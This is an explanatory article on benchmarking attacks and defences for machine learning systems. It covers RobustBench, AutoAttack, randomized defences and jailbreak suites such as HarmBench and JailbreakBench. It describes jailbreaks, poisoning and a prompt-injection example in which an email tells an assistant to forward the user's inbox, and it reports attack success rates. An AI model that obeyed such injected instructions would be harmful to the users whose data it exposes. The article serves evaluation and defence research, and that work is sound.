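# Transparent benchmarks for attacks and defences on machine learning systems

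## What a benchmark of attacks and defences is, and what makes it transparent

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. An attack is an input, or a change to training data, that someone chooses to make a model do what its owner or user does not want, or to extract private information from it. A defence is a change to a model, or to the system around it, that is meant to make attacks fail. A safeguard is a defence that a developer runs in a deployed product to prevent misuse. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted between 2021 and July 2024. A benchmark is a shared test that lets readers compare the results of such papers.

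A benchmark of attacks and defences has six parts. The target model is the system under attack. The threat model defines the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and resource limits. The other parts are a set of attacks, a judge (a program, a model or a person) that decides whether each attack succeeded, a metric that turns those decisions into a score, and a published ranking.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), for example, ranks image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. On one of its leaderboards, the targets sort small photographs into ten classes. The attacker knows everything about the classifier and may shift each pixel value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The attacks are a standard suite of four programs, and the judge only compares the classifier's answer with the correct label. The metric is robust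 accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried. In 2021 the top model labelled 92.23% of untouched pictures correctly and 66.56% of attacked ones.

Benchmarks for chatbots have the same parts, but judging is harder because a person or a program must read each answer and decide whether it gives harmful help. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents one such benchmark, JailbreakBench, as open to any attack or defence, with one set of metrics for all of them and an archive of the attacks.

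### Kinds of attack

An evasion attack alters the input to a model. For example, small changes to a stop sign's appearance have led classifiers to label it as a speed limit sign.

Language models brought two more kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help it should refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In prompt injection, the hostile text comes from a third party. For example, a stranger sends an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the user's whole inbox, and an assistant summarising the email follows it. Vassilev and colleagues classify jailbreaks under "direct prompting" and call the email case "indirect prompt injection". Others use the terms more loosely, so it helps to check who wrote the hostile text.

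Poisoning happens earlier, during training. A spammer might feed a mail filter messages that teach it to let his advertisements through. Vassilev and colleagues trace poisoning attacks on spam filters back to 2008. Privacy attacks try to extract information the model has learned. Someone who can query a hospital's diagnostic model may be able to work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data.

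### Threat models and access

These attackers differ in what counts as success and in what they are allowed to do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats the threat model as part of the defence, and divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The makers of a malware detector, for example, may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, and not about harmless programs flagged as malicious.

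They argue that without a threat model, a claim that a defence works is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can replace the whole picture or flip bits in the model's weights. Someone who fools a classifier with larger changes than its threat model allows has learned something useful about the classifier but has not refuted its designers' claim.

An attacker's knowledge depends largely on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access sees the model's weights and its gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. An attacker with black-box access sees only outputs. Gray-box access is partial, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights. A defence that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack under the same limits, but the reverse is not necessarily true,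 so Carlini and colleagues concentrate on white-box tests. They also adopt Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

### Why a score under attack is only an upper bound

Take a classifier f and n test inputs x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ. Let Δ be the set of changes that the threat model allows. Let c(x, y) equal 1 if f gives x the label y, and 0 if it does not. The exact robust accuracy is then

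R = (1/n) · Σᵢ min { c(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) : δ ∈ Δ }

For each test input, the formula takes the worst outcome that any allowed change can produce, then averages over the inputs. A picture counts towards R only if the classifier labels it correctly under every change in Δ.

Nobody can compute R exactly in practice for classifiers of useful size, because there are far too many changes to try. Croce and colleagues note that, for the usual limits on pixel changes, the problem is NP-hard (no fast general solution is known) even for networks with a single layer. Testers instead run an attack, which searches some of the allowed changes and settles on one for each input. They record c for that change, whereas the formula calls for the minimum over all of Δ. The value of c for one change can't be lower than that minimum, so the measured score is either equal to R or higher. If the measured score is 75%,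 the true value could be 75%, 40% or zero.

Using several attacks tightens the bound, provided the tester counts an input as robust only when all of them fail on it. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on half of the pictures and another fools it on the other half. Each alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but together they give 0%. "Certified" methods mathematically prove a minimum value for R, but Croce and colleagues leave them out of their rankings because that minimum is often far too low.

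An early example from a long record of broken defences shows how loose the upper bound can be. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) compared defences under their original tests and under stronger attacks. On one set of photographs, with the same limit on pixel changes, a defence called PixelDefend had originally scored 75%, and adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked pictures, had scored 47%. The stronger attack took PixelDefend below 10%. For adversarial training, the team could report only that the true figure was below 47%. The weak test had overstated PixelDefend's robustness so much that it ranked the two defences in the wrong order.

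Testing a model on randomly drawn inputs gives an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise. But Uesato and colleagues point out that the score against a chosen attacker errs only in favour of the defence. More test pictures would not fix this, because the error comes from an incomplete search of the allowed changes to each picture. They call the gap between true and measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attacker. Random trials are a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, while an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly.

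An attack can also be weak because of how it is implemented in software. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) ran 102 attacks on nine neural networks, with the same cap on queries to the model for each attack. They scored each attack by its "optimality", which measures how close it comes to the best result achieved by all the attacks combined, over the whole range of permitted change sizes. One well-known attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, on the same image dataset. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the function the attack tries to maximise. A tester using the second library would have reported the same defence as more robust than a tester using the first.

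For language models, the usual metric is the attack success rate (ASR). The measured rate should be a lower bound on what a more determined attacker could reach, but this depends on the judge that decides whether each attack succeeded. Scoring an attack on a classifier only requires comparing two labels, but a judge of chatbot answers can mistake a useless reply for a dangerous one, and the measured rate may then be higher than the true rate. Testers also define ASR differently. Some compute it as the share of attempts that succeed, and others as the share of attacker goals achieved at least once in many attempts.

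### Getting the same result again

A reader who doubts a score can try to obtain it again, which could mean three different things. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) takes its terms for these from the National Academies' report *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019).

Reproducibility means that an independent team gets consistent results from the same data, code and computing environment. For a benchmark, this means that the team runs the published attack on the published model and gets about the same robust accuracy, though the figures may differ slightly if the methods involve randomness. Replicability means that a new study of the same question gets consistent results with its own data. For example, another team might test the same defence on new pictures, perhaps with its own attack. Generalizability is the extent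 to which a result holds in other settings, such as on larger models or against other kinds of change.

Olszewski and colleagues also distinguish indirect studies of reproducibility, which check whether the artefacts behind a result (code, data, model weights and logs) are available, from direct studies, which run them. They did both in their survey of machine learning papers at security conferences, and 60% of the papers failed the availability check because they came without code.

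Evaluations of attacks and defences need to be reproducible, but reproducibility does not guarantee that their results are correct. Olszewski and colleagues warn that anyone who reruns faulty code reproduces its errors. A weak attack, for example, will give the same inflated score for a defence in every laboratory that runs it. Released code does, however, let other researchers read the attack, see why it failed and write a better one.

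### What a reader must be able to check

Official guidance only partly covers what to disclose. NIST released a draft on benchmark practice for comment in early 2026 and wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". The AAIMES Network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from an international group of government AI institutes, does not cover tests of safeguards or adversarial probing. The closest templates come from related kinds of test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a reporting checklist for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and much of it also applies to benchmarks of attacks and defences.

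As a working definition, a benchmark of attacks and defences is transparent if a reader can check the following:

- The threat model, since without it no experiment can count against the claim.
- The exact version of the target, with its settings and whatever safeguards were on, since any of these can change while the product keeps its name.
- The attack code and the budget of attempts, queries and computing time, since an attack may fail because it was faulty or because it stopped early.
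- The judge, with its instructions and its record of agreement with human graders, since the same answers can yield very different scores.
- Every trial, including the failures, since a best result means little without the number of tries behind it.
- Who paid for the test and on what terms, since a sponsor may have a stake in the score.

The target's safeguards are easy to overlook. McCaslin and colleagues describe developers who publish results only for models with safeguards applied. These results make a model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak.

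The choice of judge and budget can greatly change a benchmark's results. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three language models and scored the answers in several ways. One family of attacks, which relies on less common languages, had a mean success rate of 96.0% when the judge was a simple keyword search, and 2.7% when the judge was a language model with a scoring guide. A reader who didn't know which judge was used would learn almost nothing from either figure. Nguyen and colleagues also found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

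*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) supports the demand for publishing every trial. Most jailbreaks have adjustable settings that substantially affect their success rates, yet papers often report results for only a few settings. It proposes reporting two more figures: the gap between an attack's best success rate and its average across all the settings tried, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded under at least one setting. Readers cannot calculate either figure from a paper that reports only its best run.

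Money is among the least fully disclosed details in evaluation reports. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) graded 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems from 0 to 2 for how fully they disclosed each kind of context. The average score was 1.25 for the scope of the evaluation, 0.35 for the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the testers were chosen and paid. On this last item, 17 of the 20 reports disclosed nothing. In a well-known case, the research group Epoch AI built the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, under a contract that required OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI conceded that many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known of the arrangement, and that its first public announcement of the partnership had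 not explained OpenAI's access to the data.

Full disclosure has a drawback specific to this field, because a complete record of a successful jailbreak is also a set of instructions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government's innovation department, recommends openness by default, except for details that would help people misuse a model. It says those details should go to the developer or to government institutes, and the public should get a general description of the data and the set-up. McCaslin and colleagues similarly suggest that developers leave sensitive details out of their own reports, show them to an independent third party, and print that party's statement alongside the results. Readers then also need to know who pays the third party.

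## Standard attacks and entry rules for image classifiers

RobustBench, the ranking of image classifiers described above, runs the same attacks on every entry and excludes the kinds of classifier for which those attacks often give inflated scores.

### The limit on pixel changes

A computer stores a colour picture as three whole numbers from 0 to 255 per pixel, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually divide them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. RobustBench's largest ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. A classifier receives each picture as a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. An attack adds a change δ, another list of 3,072 numbers.

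The threat model limits the size of δ, and a norm is a rule for measuring that size. The two norms that RobustBench uses are

‖δ‖∞ = maxⱼ |δⱼ|  and  ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σⱼ δⱼ²)

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one number, and the ℓ₂ norm is the ordinary length of δ. A limit of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm (about 0.031) lets the attacker change all 3,072 numbers, each by at most 8 steps out of 255. A red value of 100 could become anything from 92 to 108. Even if the attacker uses only whole steps, 17 choices for each number give about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible changes to a single picture, so nobody can try them all.

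The other CIFAR-10 ranking for attacks limits changes to 0.5 in the ℓ₂ norm. Within that limit, an attacker could change one number by 127 steps or every number by about 2.3 steps. The ℓ∞ limit rules out the 127-step change but allows changes with an ℓ₂ length of up to 1.74. Each limit therefore allows some changes that the other forbids, so a score under one norm is a poor guide to the score under the other.

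Croce and colleagues took these limits from earlier papers, which chose them so that the correct label should stay the same after any allowed change. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the limit is 4/255. According to notes in RobustBench's ranking, several classifiers depart slightly from the rules by using 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.

Croce and colleagues call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient, since a real attacker might rotate or recolour a picture instead. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review with a testing toolkit, describes a 2023 study that tested 16 classifiers against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Under the worst of these attacks, the classifiers were less accurate than random guessing.

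Robustness within the limit does not always carry over to ordinary disturbances either. In a demonstration from RobustBench's documentation, Croce and colleagues added heavy fog to CIFAR-10 pictures. An undefended classifier labelled 74.4% of them correctly, compared with 31.1% for a classifier that has a robust accuracy of 59.53% on the main ranking. Adversarial training does help on average over many kinds of corruption. RobustBench keeps separate rankings for these corruptions.

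### From submission to published score

RobustBench was a response to problems with earlier shared tests. RobustML, a website that collected claims about defences, relied entirely on volunteers to attack those defences, and too few did. Competitions at the NeurIPS conference in 2017 and 2018 closed on a fixed date, so they could rank only the defences available at the time. Another benchmark, DEEPSEC, averaged results over several attacks, although an attacker can use the most effective one.

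In the benchmark by Croce and colleagues, the maintainers run a default attack on every entry, independently of the people who designed the defence. Most entries are classifiers from papers at leading conferences. The maintainers also invite anyone with a stronger attack to report its result through a template in the project's code repository.

For each classifier, the ranking gives the accuracy on unmodified images, the robust accuracy under the default attack, and the "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest any attack has produced. It also lists the network's architecture, publication venue and any extra training data. A companion library, the Model Zoo, lets anyone download the weights of most entries and run attacks on them. Some designers have declined to include their models.

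### AutoAttack step by step

The default attack is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built from two new attacks and two existing ones. It runs them in this order:

1. **APGD with cross-entropy.** Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes a picture in many small steps, using the gradient to increase the classifier's error while staying within the limit. Testers used to choose the step size by hand. APGD adjusts it automatically. Here it measures error by cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers.
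2. **APGD with the difference of logits ratio.** Logits are the raw scores that a classifier gives to each class. Multiplying them all by a large constant changes no label, but it can make the cross-entropy gradient almost vanish. This version measures error by a ratio of gaps between scores, in which the constant cancels out.
3. **Targeted FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest change that moves a picture into a particular wrong class. It can find errors that the other two miss because it pursues a different goal.
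4. **Square Attack.** This black-box attack can succeed where the gradients mislead the other three.

Each attack runs only on the pictures that the previous ones failed to break. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly. Attack A breaks 300 of these, which leaves 600 and gives a robust accuracy of 60%. Attack B, run alone, breaks 280 and gives 62%. Both attacks break the same 180 pictures, while only A breaks another 120 and only B another 100. Together they break 400, so the robust accuracy is 50%. If A runs first, B needs to run only on the remaining 600 pictures, of which it breaks 100. Averaging the two separate scores would give 61%, which overstates the classifier's robustness against an attacker who can use both.

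RobustBench's documentation includes results from a small run of the two versions of APGD on 50 pictures. The classifier labelled 46 correctly before the attacks. The cross-entropy version made it mislabel 19 of those, leaving 27 correct, or 54%. The other version made it mislabel one more, for a final score of 52%. A plain PGD attack on the same pictures had left 58% correct. The full ranking gives this classifier 59.53%, which shows that a score from 50 pictures is only a rough estimate.

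Croce and Hein list badly chosen attack settings and gradient masking as two frequent causes of inflated scores. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the classifier's errors. AutoAttack addresses the first cause by leaving the tester no settings to choose. The number of steps and restarts is fixed, and the attack adjusts the step size automatically. Researchers who test their own defence can no longer weaken the attack by accident, and two laboratories that test the same classifier should get the same score, apart from small differences due to random starting points.

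In the original study, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published defences. According to Talluri's summary, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. Many of the published figures had come from weak testing, and AutoAttack exposed this with a fixed procedure that was not tailored to individual defences.

AutoAttack's score is still only an upper bound on a defence's true robustness. Talluri cites a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. *Less is more*, a study of AutoAttack's components, found that shorter sequences of attacks often perform nearly as well as the full one with far less computing.

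### Testing the attacks themselves

The results from a standard suite depend on the quality of its code. Cinà and colleagues made their comparison of 102 attacks with AttackBench, a framework that ranks attacks instead of defences. They report that software libraries often contain rewritten versions of attacks that nobody has checked against the original code. Some have bugs, and others are weaker than the originals in ways that are easy to miss. This helps explain why the same attack scored so differently across libraries.

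AttackBench reports that researchers enforce computing budgets inconsistently. For example, an attack with 100 steps and five restarts may query the model 500 times, so comparing it with an attack that stops after 100 queries would be unfair. AttackBench prevents this by setting the same cap on queries for every attack.

To calculate optimality, the framework first records the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found for each picture. These records give a reference curve of robust accuracy against the permitted size of change, and an attack scores 100% if its own curve matches the reference. Suppose robust accuracy at a limit of 4/255 is 60% on both curves, but at 8/255 it is 50% on the attack's curve and 40% on the reference. The attack loses credit for the gap at 8/255, which a test at 4/255 alone would not show.

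The reference curve comes from a search, so a perfect score means only that no other attack in the comparison did better.

### The three entry rules

RobustBench admits a classifier only if it has useful gradients, uses no randomness and runs no optimization loop when it labels an image. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules usually make attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust.

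The rule about gradients excludes, for example, defences that round every pixel value to one of a few levels before classifying the picture. A very small change usually disappears in the rounding, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero. A larger change within the limit may still flip the label. Attacks that need no gradients exist, but they tend to be weaker. A tester can also replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, but this takes work for each defence and is hard to standardize. The rule excludes little of value, since Croce and colleagues knew of no competitive defence that depended on zero gradients alone.

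Excluding randomness has a bigger drawback, because randomness is useful for proving guarantees. Randomized smoothing, for example, classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote, which makes it possible to certify that no small change can alter the answer. But randomness also makes defences harder to evaluate. Some defences add random noise to the picture or to the network, so the gradient differs between runs. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over many runs, called expectation over transformation (EoT), but this is not always enough. Even the meaning of robust accuracy becomes unclear, because the same picture may get the right label on one run and the wrong one on the next.

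Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that defences rarely need their randomness. They point out that an attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly. If a random classifier labels an attacked picture correctly with probability p, it labels all N submissions correctly with probability pᴺ, which is about 35% for p = 0.9 and N = 10. A classifier with fixed noise returns the same label every time, so resubmitting the picture doesn't help the attacker.

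They then compared three defences that use random noise with versions that used the same noise on every run. Fixing the noise made almost no difference to a defence built on an energy-based model, which scores how typical a picture looks. For randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of a picture, the difference vanished with about five copies, far fewer than the usual 100. DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then cleans it with an image generator, fell from 88% to 67% with one fixed noise pattern. It scored 83% when it alternated between two patterns and matched the original with three.

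The DiffPure result is harder to interpret than the others. Only the version with a single pattern would satisfy RobustBench's rule, and it lost 21 points. But all these figures come from standard attacks and may be too high. According to Talluri, later research found that defences of this type fail when the attacker computes the gradients correctly, so some of the lost points may never have reflected real robustness.

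The ban on optimization loops excludes defences that solve a small search problem for each picture before labelling it, for instance by adjusting the picture repeatedly until it looks more typical of the training data. To attack such a defence with gradients, a tester has to trace the effect of each pixel through every round of adjustment, which is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation. Croce and colleagues say that these defences usually need attacks with hand-made objectives. Because of the ban, RobustBench cannot be used to test whether the approach works.

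Croce and colleagues admit that the rules may bias the ranking towards certain kinds of defence. They chose to exclude some defences rather than publish unreliable scores, and promised to relax the rules if someone found a dependable standard test for the excluded kinds.

Classifiers can also satisfy all three rules and still hinder standard attacks. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) studied defences whose error changes so abruptly between nearby points that the gradient at any single point is a poor guide. They averaged gradients over many nearby pictures to get a better one. This reduced the robust accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All on CIFAR-10 from 48.2% to 30.7%. k-Winners-Take-All is a network without randomness that passes on only its strongest internal signals. RobustBench admitted a classifier of this type, whose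 robust accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% after a run with many more restarts of Square Attack.

### A randomized network with a score of 82.6%

Anyone can submit results to Papers With Code 2's *Adversarial Robustness on CIFAR-10*, which has no entry rules. The top result of only five scores 82.6% under AutoAttack, and the best from another team scores 68.06%. RobustBench ranks that second team's classifier eighth. The best figure on RobustBench was 71.07% for some time and had risen to 73.71% by April 2026. The network with 82.6% is not on RobustBench, whose rule against randomness would exclude it.

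The network comes from *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis, 2021). Its internal units are in small groups. In each group, one randomly chosen unit passes on its signal and the others output zero. Units that respond more strongly are more likely to be chosen. The same image can therefore take a different path through the network each time.

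To account for randomness, they averaged the gradient over 20 runs. The lower of their two results was then 79.00%, and they concluded that the decrease was negligible. Under a standard PGD attack, their network scored 84.3%, compared with 55.78% for an ordinary network of the same size and training.

Several results suggest that the gain of almost 30 points from changing the internal units reflects a failed attack rather than a remarkable advance. Panousis and colleagues themselves wrote that the random paths obstruct the attacker, which is the effect RobustBench's rule is meant to exclude. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that AutoAttack did much worse against random defences than a simpler attack that averages gradients. AutoAttack searches for a change that fools the classifier once, but an attack on a random classifier must fool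 it on most runs. AutoAttack's special mode for random defences did even worse than its standard mode.

Other randomised defences have also scored highly. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a random combination of networks that scored 90.8% under AutoAttack, well above anything on RobustBench. Its designers took the score as support for the view that a convincing test needs attacks designed with complete knowledge of the model, rather than as a record. "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", another heavily randomised defence, scored 61.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024) reduced this to 11% with an attack tailored to the defence.

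Averaging gradients, as Panousis and colleagues did, does not guarantee a strong attack either. Eustratiadis and colleagues chose four randomised defences whose designers had all averaged gradients in their own tests. Their smoothing method lowered the accuracy of one defence under attack from 58.6% to 37.6%.

None of this shows that the 82.6% figure is wrong. But nobody outside the design team seems to have published an attack on the network, so the only evidence for the figure is still the designers' own tests. The figure does not belong in the same column as scores for classifiers on which AutoAttack is more reliable.

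### The current ranking

In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking for the 8/255 limit contained 98 defended classifiers, none newer than 2024. The top-ranked classifier, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), correctly labels 93.68% of unmodified images and 73.71% of attacked ones.

Ranking by the AutoAttack column alone gives a different winner, MeanSparse, at 75.28%. MeanSparse modifies an already trained classifier to suppress small internal variations. A stronger attack, which uses a smooth approximation to get useful gradients through the added parts, has since reduced its score to 73.10%. Bunzel (2026) used the AutoAttack figure in *VanillaBench*, a study of how much ordinary accuracy these defences sacrifice, and so still named MeanSparse the most robust model.

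The correction affects more than the order of two entries. MeanSparse modifies another classifier on the list, as does a defence that adds a "neural ODE" block, a layer that treats the network's calculation as a continuous process. The table compares each modified classifier with the original, using RobustBench's figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

| Modified classifier | Best known score of the starting model | AutoAttack score after the change | Best known score after the change |
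|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, AutoAttack showed an improvement, but a further attack eliminated it. For the neural ODE entry, the further attack reused changes that worked on the starting model. The figures therefore leave no evidence that the modifications helped, though they do not prove harm, because the starting models' scores are also upper bounds.

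AutoAttack can warn testers about such cases by flagging its own result when it looks unreliable. The maintainers then run additional attacks and invite others to do the same. The ranking shows no such flag for the MeanSparse entries, so outside attacks remain necessary even for classifiers that pass the entry rules and are not flagged.

### What the ranking compares

Even a correct score does not show why one entry beats another. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, complain that rankings like RobustBench mix the effect of a training method with those of model size, training schedule and synthetic data. The top RobustBench entry, for instance, is a very large network trained on 300 million synthetic images.

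Network size can change a RobustBench score by several points. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) has three entries that all used 100 million synthetic images. The smallest network scores 58.50%, a larger one 63.38% and the largest 66.10%. Synthetic data can matter even more. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) has one entry that used 20 million synthetic images and scores 67.73%, and another of roughly similar network size that used none and scores 57.09%. Many neighbouring entries in the ranking differ by less than one point, so a new method could climb many places merely because its designers could afford a bigger network.

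The ranking discloses these details, but readers have to look for them. Its "extra data" column shows a cross for the leader because the column does not count synthetic images. The 300 million synthetic images appear only in a note below the title. Pan and Yao also warn that using so many may make the training data similar enough to the test data to inflate the scores.

Pan and Yao's benchmark covers fast adversarial training, a family of methods that reduce the heavy computation needed to train on attacked images. For each dataset, every method trains the same network architecture with the same schedule and settings, and none may use outside or synthetic data. Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase, trained each three times, and measured robust accuracy, training time and memory use.

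On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training of a small network, ResNet-18, scored 44.33% under AutoAttack. Averaging the network's weights over the course of training, which works with many methods, raised the score by about six points to 50.49%. That version took 7,027 seconds, while two of the fast methods, NuAT and LIET, came within half a point of its score in 2,937 and 2,605 seconds respectively. These gaps between methods are much smaller than the effects of network size and synthetic data on RobustBench.

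Over repeated runs, a method called ELLE averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, so a single run could have made it look either competitive or worthless. RobustBench scores one finished classifier per entry, so its scores don't show whether the same training would work a second time.

The controls have drawbacks. A method that does well on a small network may not do well on a large one, and shared settings may suit some methods better than others. Rewritten methods may also perform differently from the originals, as Cinà and colleagues found with some of the attacks in attack libraries. FastAT Benchmark is the better guide for choosing a training method, while RobustBench is more useful for finding the most robust classifier available, regardless of how it was built.

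RobustBench lists each classifier's accuracy on unmodified images but not the accuracy the same network would have without its defence, so readers can't tell how much the defence lowers accuracy. Bunzel estimated the undefended accuracy for 96 of the 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers and found an average loss of 7.59 percentage points. For more than half of them he used figures from a related architecture, but the average loss was similar, at 7.92 points, for the 41 with an exact match.

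## Shared test suites for jailbreaks and prompt injection

RobustBench can run the same attacks on every entry because, for image classifiers, the attacker can change pixels only within a set limit, each picture has one correct label, and the target is a single network. Usually none of these conditions holds for chatbots and agents, so the designers of their test suites must make more choices, and those choices can change a score as much as the model does.

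### What changes when the target is a language model

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, define a jailbreak as the solution to a search problem:

find P ∈ T* such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

Here G is a harmful goal, P is a prompt, and LLM(P) is the model's answer. T* is the set of token sequences of any length, where tokens are the word fragments a model reads. Unlike the set Δ in the formula for robust accuracy, T* has no limit, because a user can type anything. Testers can't report robustness at a bound such as 8/255, so they limit the attacker's effort, for example by capping the number of queries.

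A chatbot's answer can also fall between refusing and helping. For example, a model may agree to write malicious code but produce code that doesn't run. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counts this as a success for the attacker, since otherwise an incompetent model would look safe.

The target is also often a whole product, which may include a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), filters on inputs and outputs, and tools such as email or web search. A product's low attack success rate could come entirely from a filter.

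### What the threat model must specify

An attacker may try to make a model write harmful text or, if the model is an agent, take a harmful action such as making a bank transfer. JailbreakBench labels each submitted attack as white-box, black-box or transfer, according to the attacker's access to the target model. A transfer attack is one that the attacker developed on one model and reused on another. The benchmark also forbids attackers to change the system prompt or write the beginning of the model's answer.

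The number of turns in the conversation greatly affects the ASR. In 2026 Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared attacks that use a single message with attacks spread over several. With several messages, the ASR rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% against Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by almost 35 points against Nova Lite. The two rates differed by more than 15 points in either direction for eight of the 15 models, so nobody could have predicted the multi-turn ranking from the single-turn ranking. Settings also affect the ASR. Switching on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast reduced its multi-turn ASR by about 45 points.

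A benchmark needs to define what counts as an attempt, as well as limit the number allowed. In Chao and colleagues' 2024 results, one attack needed an average of 34 queries per goal against Vicuna, an early open model, while another used 256,000. A third needed only two, but that figure excludes the queries its designers had used beforehand to refine a template.

For agents, the threat model should cover the available tools and how much the user leaves the agent to decide. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash in a simulated bank succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the user had left the choice of action open, and in 13.9% when the user had specified everything.

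### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Both suites date from early 2024. Mazeika and colleagues had found that earlier papers on automated attacks used at least nine different test set-ups, which overlapped so little that nobody could tell which attack was best.

HarmBench consists of 510 "behaviours", which are harmful things a model should not do. Of these, 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of background material and 110 come with an image. The designers removed requests that many people would make for good reasons, and wanted tasks for which a model would help more than a search engine. In a small check, one designer searched online for answers to 20 behaviours from each of two older collections and to 20 of HarmBench's requests with background material. The designer found answers for about half of the older behaviours and none of the 20 from HarmBench.

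A test has three steps. The attack turns each behaviour into test prompts, the model answers them, and a judge decides whether each answer shows the behaviour. For a behaviour y and N test prompts x₁, …, x_N,

ASR = (1/N) · Σᵢ c(f_T(xᵢ), y)

where f_T(xᵢ) is the model's answer, stopped after T tokens, and c is 1 if the judge sees the behaviour and 0 if not. This ASR is a share of test prompts, not of attacker goals. HarmBench fixes T at 512. Earlier papers had each chosen their own value, and Mazeika and colleagues found that this choice alone could change the ASR by up to 30% under the keyword-based judges then in use. They also reserved 100 behaviours for development and 410 for testing, and forbade anyone to tune an attack or defence on the test set.

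They then ran 18 attacks against 33 models and defences. Every attack failed badly against at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones from the same family.

JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories. It fixes the goals, system prompts, answer length and judge. Submitters choose the attack's code and settings, because Chao and colleagues wanted to support adaptive attacks, which must differ from one defence to the next. Submitters may not use the official judge while developing their attacks, because they could end up fooling the judge instead of the model. The suite stores artefacts for each entry, including the prompts, the answers and the judge's decisions, so readers can inspect individual successful attacks. Its public ranking reuses RobustBench's code.

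The results on Llama 2, a model from 2023, show why a suite needs several attacks. Of the four attacks in the first version of JailbreakBench, two succeeded on 0% of the goals, one on 3% and one on 90%.

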